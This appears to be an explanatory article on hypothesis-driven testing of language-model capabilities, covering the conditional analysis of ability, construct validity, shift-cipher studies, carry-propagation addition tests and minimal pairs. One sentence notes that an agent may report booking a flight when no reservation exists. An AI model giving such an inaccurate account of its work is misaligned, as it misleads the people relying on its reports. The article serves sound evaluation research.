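# Hypothesis-Driven Testing of AI Capabilities and Analysis of Failure Modes

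## What it means to say that a model can or cannot do something

AI capability testing means giving an AI system tasks and scoring the results to find out what it can do. Developers use the scores to compare models, regulators use them to judge risks, and companies use them to decide whether a system could take over part of their work. A score shows how the system did on particular questions under particular settings, but a claim such as "the model can do arithmetic" extends to questions that nobody has asked it yet. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that inferring such a claim from a score assumes a theory of what it is to be capable at a task. Most evaluations don't state that theory.

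In hypothesis-driven testing, the tester states a falsifiable claim about a model's capability, works out how the model would behave if the claim were true and how it would behave if something else explained its successes, and builds tasks on which those predictions differ. The analysis of failure modes, or recurring kinds of error, applies the same method to wrong answers. Both depend on what it means to say that a model "can" do something.

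### The parts of a test

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the numbers that define the function, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. To produce a whole answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The best-known setting for this choice is temperature, and raising it makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with any one sample from it.

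The prompt is the text that goes into the model. An item is one question or task together with its rule for counting an answer as correct, and a benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a method for turning the results into a score. The test conditions are everything outside the model that can change its answers, such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, and the available tools.

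Many current systems are agents, which act over many steps by running code, searching the web or changing files. A model becomes an agent through a scaffold, also known as a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, calls the tools, stores information and runs the model repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as agent = model + harness. Scoring an agent takes some care about what counts as success, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end.

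Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold can change the result substantially. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those scores come from different models, so part of the gap may not come from the tools. On a test of up-to-date factual questions, adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% relative to the same model without them. People can also be part of the system. In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

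The boundary between a model and its test conditions is partly a convention. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw it at the function itself, so that even the software that cuts text into tokens belongs to the test conditions. They add, as a rule of thumb, that a feature that stays fixed across all tests of a model may as well count as part of the model. On this view, a very elaborate scaffold makes a new model, and so does fine-tuning (further training that alters the weights). Whatever convention a tester adopts, a capability claim needs to specify both the model and the test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists these as identity conditions (name, version, fine-tuned or not) and operational context (means of access, settings, tools, budget).

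### Turning a capability into tasks

A tester cannot directly observe a capability such as adding or detecting forgeries, so the tester has to choose tasks and success criteria that stand in for it. This choice is called the operationalisation. Addition of positive two-digit integers is easy to operationalise. Each query is a pair of numbers, and an answer succeeds if it equals their sum. The tester must still turn each pair into a prompt. "What is 23 + 34?" and "Give the sum of 23 and 34" pose the same query, but a model may handle one better than the other.

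Harding and Sharadin illustrate a harder case with a man who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The obvious test is to hand him some vases and compare his verdicts with the known facts. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, his success supports the claim only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. A benchmark fixes one such choice of test as a dataset and a metric. This lets laboratories compare results, but the fixed tasks don't fully measure what people care about when they use the model. Most capabilities of interest also have no benchmark. A capability therefore can't be defined as a benchmark score, although the score can be evidence of it.

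### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin look for a definition of capability by examining the flaws in a crude test, under which a model counts as having a capability if it succeeds on one query under one set of conditions.

A model may succeed once by luck. A program that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random could produce any correct answer that a language model has given. Evidence for a capability therefore has to come from reliable success over a range of suitable queries. How reliable the success must be depends on the claim. For a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single success on any query may be reason enough for concern.

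One failure may be equally uninformative, because competence and performance can differ. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it without assuming that the system knows anything in the human sense. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a well-prepared student may panic and perform badly. The distinction comes up often with language models, since adding a few worked examples to the prompt can raise a score without changing the weights.

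Reliability and competence together suggest a simple definition: a model can do X if there is some set of test conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners work with something like this definition, but they reject it because it allows success by coincidence. The vase expert could score perfectly on a test without being able to detect a forgery. He might have seen every vase in the test before, along with its label, or he might be sorting the vases by their state of repair, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the fakes.

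In their example for language models, a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. The simple definition also allows a prompt template that inserts the precomputed answer to each sum, such as "output 58" before 24 + 34 or "output 91" before 45 + 46. With this template, a model that can only copy succeeds on every pair of numbers. Success under one favourable set of conditions is therefore not enough to show that a model has a capability, because the conditions themselves may supply the answer.

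### "Trying" without intentions

Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis of model abilities adapts an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their analysis, a model can do X if there are test conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries: if the output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. They call the "if" part "trying" for short, but say the analysis doesn't depend on whether that word is accurate. The model need not want or intend anything. A good explanation of its output is one that predicts what would have happened had the input been different.

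That yields a test a laboratory can run. An output counts as directed at a task if two things hold:

- the answer changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task;
- the answer stays the same when the tester alters something that does not matter.

If the model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model instructed to output 57 keeps producing 57 when the sum changes, so it was not "trying" to add. If it was repeating the number in the instruction, then changing that number to 61 should change the answer to 61. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57. In that case, the answer should vary when "plus" replaces "+".

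Neither condition for trying requires a correct answer. A model that consistently answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, each one too low, counts as trying and failing, which is evidence of inability. The full procedure is to run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail a test of trying that was fixed in advance, and check whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

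Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, commonly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The trained model produces hate speech far less often, but the right prompt can still elicit it. The conditional account explains this as a change in how often the model tries to produce hate speech, not in what happens when it tries. A filter that blocks harmful text before it reaches the user also masks the model's capability, although the combined system of model and filter lacks that capability.

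### Where the account strains

Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the capability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin raise this objection to their own conditional account. Philosophers discuss a similar human case, a dancer who could dance if she tried but whose nerves stop her from ever really trying. The proposed repair is to require that some action open to the subject would lead to success if tried. For a language model, an action is open to the degree that the model is likely to produce it. This works, but it makes capability a matter of degree. It also leaves testers with a practical problem, because they cannot tell from outside whether a model never tries or nobody has yet got it to try. The strength of a claim that a model cannot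 do something therefore depends on how thoroughly testers have searched for conditions under which it might.

Discarding outputs creates a different weakness. A model might add correctly when no digit carries over and guess otherwise. Its guesses will shift when the wording shifts, so the test classes them as not trying and discards them. Only easy sums with correct answers remain, and a careless tester would credit the model with two-digit addition in general. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by treating the evidence as weaker when more outputs are discarded and when the surviving queries cover a narrower range. Testers should report both with the result, because without them the procedure can make incompetence look like a lack of effort.

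The test also assumes that a tester can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones. In translation nearly every change to the input matters. And models do react to changes that should not matter. Jo and Wilson build this into a formula for the result on a single item:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on item i and θᵢ is the capability the tester wants to measure. The terms s, r and g are the shifts due to the wording x, the sampling settings h and the surrounding context c, and εᵢ is random noise. Theories of human testing usually treat all departure from θ as noise that averages out. Jo and Wilson argue that in language models much of this departure is systematic, so running the same ill-suited prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A model that adds well but fails on one phrasing could count as not trying.

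Their formula comes from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, in which a capability is typically a hidden quantity or set of skills that makes right answers more or less likely. This approach suits questions about how much of a capability a model has, and compared with what. The conditional analysis is better for deciding whether a success reflects the capability at all, which a serious tester needs to do before averaging any results.

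Behaviour alone may not show which explanation is best, so Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information. If a model is given a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate while he is away, a researcher could check whether the model encodes where Maxi believes the chocolate to be, then alter that encoding and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Evidence at the third level is the strongest. It is also the scarcest, partly because it requires access to the model's weights.

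### Construct validity

A tester who is clear about what "can" means may still choose tasks that don't measure the intended capability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and much the same is true of "reasoning" in a language model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states that people care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it performs on one mathematical benchmark.

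*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides the property into several narrower ones. A mathematics test has face validity if it looks like a test of mathematics, and content validity if its items cover the important parts of the subject rather than only algebra. It has ecological validity if its items resemble the work the model will do, and predictive validity if its scores predict how well the model will do that work. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other mathematics tests, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of unrelated things.

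Some real benchmarks have weak discriminant validity. Earlier work cited in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer could raise a model's ranking on such a benchmark by making it more capable without making it safer. Validity also depends on what a test is used for. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that will classify film reviews as positive or negative, mostly for romantic comedies. A test for that job needs to include plenty of romantic comedies, but it could be a poor test for someone else's purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before testing, and state what the definition leaves out.

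### Two ways of being wrong

A tester can wrongly conclude that a model has a capability, or that it lacks one. Some psychometric models account for the corresponding errors on individual test items. Jo and Wilson describe a guess probability, which is the chance of answering correctly without the required skills, and a slip probability, which is the chance of answering incorrectly despite having them.

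People who overestimate a model give it work that it will botch, while those who underestimate it may release a system with a dangerous capability and no safeguards against it. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are much more alert to successes that overstate a model's competence than to failures that understate it, and they trace this to a reasonable wish not to see human qualities in machines. They describe two habits that lead researchers to deny competence wrongly. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when the prompt format or a tight token limit may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used a different method from humans. They argue that a general algorithm for adding counts as competence at addition even if people don't use it, though a lookup table of memorised sums does not.

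To avoid crediting a model with a capability it lacks, the tester designs items that a model relying on memory, shortcuts or copying would answer differently from one that has the capability. The tester also searches the training data for test answers, reads transcripts for signs of cheating, and runs enough items to rule out luck. To avoid denying a capability the model has, the tester first checks the test itself. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. The tester then tries to elicit the model's best performance, since a model may not display all its capabilities under default settings. If failures persist, the tester sorts them, proposes causes and intervenes on each. For example, if the errors disappear when the model has room to write out its working, the token limit caused them, and it is wrong to say that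 the model cannot do the task.

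## Turning a question about a capability into a hypothesis that can fail

Almost any result can pass for an answer to the question "Can this model decode ciphers?" A tester who sees a score of 51% could report a yes or a no. A hypothesis is more useful because it rules out some results in advance. For language models, the most productive source of hypotheses has been how developers train them.

### A prediction from next-word training

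Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next word of a text, a task called autoregression. Most of the training text comes from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that how a model was trained is a good guide to where it will fail. The idea came from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. A biologist could have predicted this from how the two birds live. A tester can make similar predictions about a language model from its training task, training text and architecture, and can know a fair amount about all three without looking inside the model.

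Their main prediction comes from Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one with the highest probability given that input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the input. The second measures how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. When a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, so the second should make no difference. But a neural network rarely learns a probability of exactly zero, so some wrong candidates keep some probability, and among those the more common text has an advantage. A model should therefore do better when the right answer is common text, even on a task where that is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that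 it actually does.

Shift ciphers made a clean test because the decoding rule is the same for every message. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The researchers encoded ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", versions altered to include unlikely words, and shuffled copies of the altered versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

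They also predicted higher accuracy on tasks that appear often in the training text. People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 appear in explanations of how ciphers work. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and 2% with a shift of 2. The difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain that difference.

A prediction about which wrong answers a model will give is riskier than one about its accuracy, because many different wrong answers are possible. McCoy and colleagues also made a prediction of this kind, that models would decode an unlikely sentence as a similar but likelier one. They tested it by changing one word in a likely sentence to an unlikely lookalike. When the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Across such sentences, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5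 produced the likely version more often than the correct one.

Two of the researchers' comparisons suggest that greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy on rare tasks. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending lists and 80% on descending ones. If sorting backwards were the problem, accuracy should have dropped on the descending lists too. For counting, the researchers compared numbers that are at least twice as common in text as their neighbours with those neighbours. The average size was the same in both groups, but accuracy was much higher when the right count was a common number.

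The approach has weaknesses, some of which McCoy and colleagues point out. Explaining traits by their purpose has misled biologists, who can invent a use for almost any trait. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they estimated frequencies from a public collection of web pages. In that collection rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that the real training data may contain a different mix of documents. That may be right, but it is a guess made after seeing the result and needs its own test. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to five models from four developers and found the same dependence on probability.

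### Did the prediction survive reasoning models?

The GPT-4 scores above come from a 2023 model that had to answer directly, whereas many later models write out intermediate steps first. The hypothesis could fail on these later models, because a model that applies the rule letter by letter has less need to guess.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, prompted models to decode one letter at a time. Before looking for the cause of the errors, they set out four accounts of what a model might be doing and drew the accuracy curve that each would produce:

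- A model that follows the rule exactly should score 100% at every shift.
- A model that follows the rule but makes occasional slips should get worse as the number of steps per letter grows.
- A model that relies on memorised examples should do best at the most common shift.
- A model that leans towards likely text should do better when the answer is a common word.

A model can count forwards or backwards through the alphabet, so a shift of 13 takes the most steps. A model that followed the rule but sometimes slipped should therefore do worst at 13, while one that relied on memory should do best there. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shifts grew and recovered between 20 and 25, as expected if it made slips, but it also jumped at 13. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that all three imperfect processes were at work: counting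 with slips, memory, and a bias towards probable answers. The results ruled out exact rule-following, even though GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same problem posed with numbers instead of letters.

o1 was a harder test of the hypothesis because OpenAI had trained it specifically to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

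The effect of task frequency, by contrast, seemed to have disappeared. In most pairs of a common and a rare task, o1 scored about the same on both. But the items might have become too easy to show the effect, so the researchers built harder ones, such as lists to sort in which every word began with the letter *i*. o1 was substantially better at sorting these lists into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which is rarer.

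Making the test harder after a disappointing result was reasonable here because the new items could also have shown no difference, though doing so can look like rescuing a favourite idea. Stronger models may well decode all these messages. If researchers respond to every perfect score by looking for harder items, no result could count against the hypothesis, so at some point they have to state which items would be hard enough.

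Newer work bears on the idea less directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift is more plausible than any other for a random string, yet every model favoured some shifts, and the favourites differed between models. In terms of Bayes' rule, the test isolates the prior by making the likelihood uninformative, although a preference for certain shifts is not the same as a preference for likely sentences. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for generating prompts, reports larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because the prompts spell out what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. A tester could check this by comparing the gains on letters that wrap around with the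 gains on letters that don't.

Developers now train agents with rewards as well as next-word prediction, which gives researchers another source of hypotheses. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers trained models from rewards alone and varied the reward. Models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to a policy that plans ahead for the best result, while those rewarded step by step came closest to one that considers only what the next step would reveal. This is stronger evidence for the general approach than the cipher results, because the researchers changed the training objective themselves and the behaviour changed with it.

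### Other sources of hypotheses

Tokenization is a rival explanation for the cipher failures, because models receive tokens instead of letters and so might struggle with any task about individual letters. McCoy and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 spell 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. Format mattered more in arithmetic, where GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the prompt used digits and 17% of the time when it used words in alternating capitals.

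Psychology offers theories about which abilities depend on which others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort 14 kinds of capability into three layers. For instance, judging an action morally often requires working out what the person believed, so if a model fails at moral judgements, a tester could check whether it can track beliefs. These relations come from research on people, and the taxonomy doesn't establish that they hold in models. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) warns against relying on human comparisons alone and calls for tests built around difficulties specific to models. The cipher work supports this view, because an ordinary benchmark for rot-13 would use ordinary sentences, on which GPT-4 did best.

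For someone whose system is already failing, earlier errors are the most practical source of hypotheses. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, treats a failure pattern as a hypothesis that combines visibly bad outputs with evidence from inside the model. Behaviour alone can also suggest a hypothesis. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, had more than a hundred model variants count repeated symbols in longer and longer sequences. Newer models often got further, but every model eventually lost count and then tended to jump to a round number such as 500, even when the true count was far away. If the models had been approximating, their errors should have grown gradually. Dai and Fan took the sudden collapse as a sign that models count with a limited supply of internal states, then tested that idea inside two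 open models. The round numbers also fit the prediction from next-word training, though Dai and Fan did not set out to test it.

### The parts of a written hypothesis

A tester needs to write down each idea as a hypothesis with six parts: the claim, the cases it covers, the predicted direction of the effect, the smallest effect that would matter, the test, and the result that would refute the claim. EvalRx, a method that links diagnosing failures to repairing them, uses hypotheses of this form.

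The wording of a claim determines how demanding its test must be. Most of McCoy and colleagues' claims are that one kind of task is harder for a model than another. A plain prompt is enough to test a comparative claim like this if both tasks get the same treatment. To claim that a model cannot do something, a tester has to give it the best possible chance of succeeding. McCoy and colleagues expected outright failure on one task, replacing each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard, so they used a prompt with worked-out steps. GPT-4 scored 0% with this prompt and 12% when the prompt also listed the replacement for every letter.

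A hypothesis should state any condition that the effect depends on. The probability hypothesis applies only to tasks on which a model makes some mistakes. Without that condition, two perfect scores would seem to refute it. The hypothesis should also state the direction of the effect, because a claim that probability "affects" accuracy would fit a result in either direction.

Testers often don't specify the smallest effect that would matter and rely on statistical significance instead. With enough items, even a small difference becomes significant. In the acronym task, GPT-4 scored 76% when the answer was a common word and 67% when it was a rare one. This nine-point difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but for some uses it would be too small to matter. The smallest difference that matters depends on the decision the test is meant to inform, and the tester can set it before seeing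 any data.

### An invented example: adding 12-digit numbers

In an invented example, a company wants a model to add 12-digit account totals, and the model has been right on every sum tried so far. Three hypotheses could explain these successes.

The first is that the model uses a general procedure that works for any pair of numbers. The second is that it recalls sums from training data. The third is that it estimates the size of the total while computing the last digits exactly. To make the third account definite, suppose the model gets the first eight digits by adding the leading digits of the two numbers and checking the next two columns for a carry. It computes the last four digits separately and joins the two parts. Interpretability research has found something similar in a real model adding two-digit numbers, so the idea is not far-fetched.

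A carry arises when a column adds up to 10 or more and passes 1 to the column on its left. If that column adds up to 9, the carry makes it 10 and travels on. In the following sum, a carry starts in the last column and travels through ten columns of this kind:

482,615,337,204 + 317,384,662,798 = 800,000,000,002

Under the third account, the model would look two columns past the front part, find two nines and miss the carry. It would answer 799,999,990,002, with the correct last four digits and a front part that is 1 too small. Changing the final 8 of the second number to a 5 gives a matching sum with no carries, whose total is 799,999,999,999. Under the third account, the model would answer this second sum correctly.

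| Type of sum | General procedure | Recalled sums | Size estimate plus last digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums printed in textbooks | Right | Right | Nearly all right |
| New random sums | Nearly all right | Nearly all wrong | Over 99% right |
| New sums with a carry through ten columns | About as accurate as on the twins | Nearly all wrong | Nearly all wrong, with the carry lost at the same column |
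| Their twins without a carry | Nearly all right | Nearly all wrong | Right |

The textbook sums can't distinguish between the three accounts, because all three predict success on them. Success on random sums would rule out recall, since there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of 12-digit numbers and no training set could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. But random sums hardly separate the other two accounts, because only one column in ten adds up to 9 and long runs of such columns almost never occur by chance. Even 99% accuracy on thousands of random sums would not show which of the two was right.

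McCoy and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The models might have had a general method that the mention helped them apply, or they might have memorised pairs of temperatures. Either would explain the improvement. The researchers used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which people rarely convert, but they still could not rule out memorisation. In a control, adding an uninformative sentence also raised accuracy, so part of the gain may have had nothing to do with temperature.

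In the invented example, the written hypothesis could look like this:

- Claim: the model adds 12-digit numbers by a general procedure.
- Cases: any two positive 12-digit whole numbers, written in digits, with no calculator or code and a direct answer.
- Direction: high accuracy on new random sums, and no fall in accuracy when a carry has to travel.
- Smallest effect that matters: a fall of 10 percentage points, beyond which the company would not use the model.
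- Test: 300 random sums, and 300 sums with a carry through ten columns, each paired with its twin.
- Refuting result: less than 90% accuracy on the random sums, or accuracy on the carry sums at least 10 points below that on the twins.

The prediction that accuracy will not fall is easy to confirm by accident, since a test with very few sums would probably miss a real fall. The test has to be large enough to detect a gap of 10 points. The tester should also look at where the errors occur. A model with a general procedure may still make occasional errors, as GPT-4 did with the ciphers, but these should be scattered across the columns. If the carry disappears at the same column every time, that is evidence for the third account.

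Passing this test would count against the two rival explanations on the list, but it would not prove that the model has a general procedure, because there may be other explanations that nobody has thought of. The test items themselves suggest one. A carry that travels through a run of nines always leaves a row of zeros, so a model that tends to write round totals might get these sums right for the wrong reason. A careful tester would also include sums in which the carry stops partway.

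### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory analysis means searching data for patterns that nobody predicted. Confirmatory analysis means fixing a prediction first and then testing it on new data. Both are necessary, but a tester who confuses them can mistake chance patterns for real ones. Among a few hundred errors, some will share a feature by chance, and a pattern found in those errors will fit them whether or not it holds for new data.

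When McCoy and colleagues read GPT-4's wrong decodings, they found errors that their theory had not predicted. A sentence about a decision influenced by "the political climate of the time" had become one about a "decryption" and a "programming language". Other errors mentioned ciphers and code breakers. Since "decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", a preference for likely text can't explain the substitution. The researchers think that words from the instructions were leaking into the answers. This explanation is plausible but still exploratory, because it is based on a handful of examples. A confirmatory test would use new sentences, with instructions that avoid the vocabulary of codes. If the explanation is right, such words should appear less often in the errors.

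*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, recounts a dispute over whether babies prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. A second group of researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes, so they ran a new experiment that varied when the bouncing occurred. Infants tended to choose the puppet from the scene with bouncing, and they split evenly when both scenes had it. The original team replied with further experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The lecture uses this dispute as an example because such exchanges are rare in AI evaluation.

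A single team can get some of the same protection by holding back part of its data. Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a statistical model of GPT-4's cipher errors to 100 words from each probability band and held out another 50 per band to test it. Some researchers also register their predictions publicly before collecting data, which is called preregistration.

In the addition example, suppose the model fails the carry sums, but the lost carries cluster at the commas between groups of three digits instead of at the column the third account predicted. The tester now has a better hypothesis, that the model handles each group separately, and needs new sums to test it, including some without commas.

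## Designing test items that rule out other explanations of success

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for his apparent ability to think. Hans tapped his hoof to answer arithmetic questions, told the time from a clock and identified the composers of musical pieces. Observers at first suspected his trainer of supplying the answers. But Hans could also perform when the trainer was absent, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

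In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst could not hide his own even when he tried. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts, Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when Hans could not see the questioner's face. A horse that could add would have succeeded in both conditions.

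Testing Clever Hans without his trainer ruled out tricks by the trainer, but the horse could still see the face of anyone else who questioned him. A horse that could add and a horse that read faces would both stop tapping at the right number, so Pfungst needed conditions in which they would behave differently. Testers of language models can build such conditions into their items in several ways, each of which rules out different explanations of success.

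### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. Linguists use pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing", where only the first is grammatical. The two sentences have the same topic and length and nearly the same words, so a model cannot use these features to pick the correct one. Minimal pairs therefore rule out any shortcut based on what the two items share.

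Paired items are most useful when the tester gives credit only if the model gets both right. On pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, a model that guesses at random gets about 50% of the items right but only about 25% of the pairs. A model that always answers yes also gets 50% of the items right, but none of the pairs.

The order of answer choices can affect a model's score, as a test of story analogies shows. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) asked models which of two stories, A or B, was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 saw 18 such problems, each in both orders. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found in that data that GPT-4 was right 16 times when the answer was A and only 11 times when it was B. Its average accuracy was 75%, but these counts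 imply that it solved only 9 to 11 of the 18 problems in both orders, or 50% to 61%. In Lewis and Mitchell's own experiments, the order affected GPT-4 but not people.

A minimal pair doesn't rule out a shortcut based on the detail that changes. For example, if every false sentence contains the word "not" and no true one does, a model could score perfectly by looking for that word. The tester also needs some pairs in which "not" makes the sentence true.

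### Changes that should not matter

A tester can also change an item in ways that leave the task the same, such as rewording it or renaming the people in it. A model with the general capability should do about as well on the altered version, while one that has memorised the item or relies on some superficial feature of it should do worse.

Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrix, a puzzle in which a three-by-three grid is filled with digits according to a pattern. The last cell is blank, and the solver has to fill it in. Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols in one version of these puzzles and moved the blank to a random cell in another.

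| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

The symbols made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models were recalling familiar runs of digits. Moving the blank cut their accuracy by about 33 points, a weakness Lewis and Mitchell would have missed if they had tested only the symbols. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it probably hadn't misread the format. GPT-3.5 located it in only six, so some of its errors may have come from confusion about the question. The models may have done better when the blank was in the last cell because filling it in amounts to continuing the text, which next-word training prepares them to do.

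The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics, into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem. Each model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 problems, and most models did worse on average than on the original problems. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

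The statistical criticism, made in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), is that chance explains much of this. A model that solves each problem with a probability of 80% will not get exactly 80 right out of every 100. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, so scores between 72% and 88% would be unremarkable. The score on the original problems is also a single draw of this kind, and for most models the fall was too small to tell apart from chance. Some of the altered problems may also have been harder, because they used larger numbers.

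The criticism is weaker against another experiment in the same paper, in which the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added clause mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost more than 17 points. Sampling error can't produce drops that large. They could partly reflect a habit of using every fact given, which usually works because word problems rarely include irrelevant ones.

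GPT-4o already scored about 95% on both the original and the renumbered problems in 2024. Today's leading models can solve far harder math problems, so testing them by changing the names and numbers in school problems is no longer very informative.

### Changes that should matter

A model that ignores the details of a question would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details. Testers therefore also need to make changes that alter the right answer, to rule out the possibility that the model is repeating a memorised solution. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the tester changes the boat so that everything fits, the answer is one crossing. A model that still answers seven has almost certainly recalled the original puzzle.

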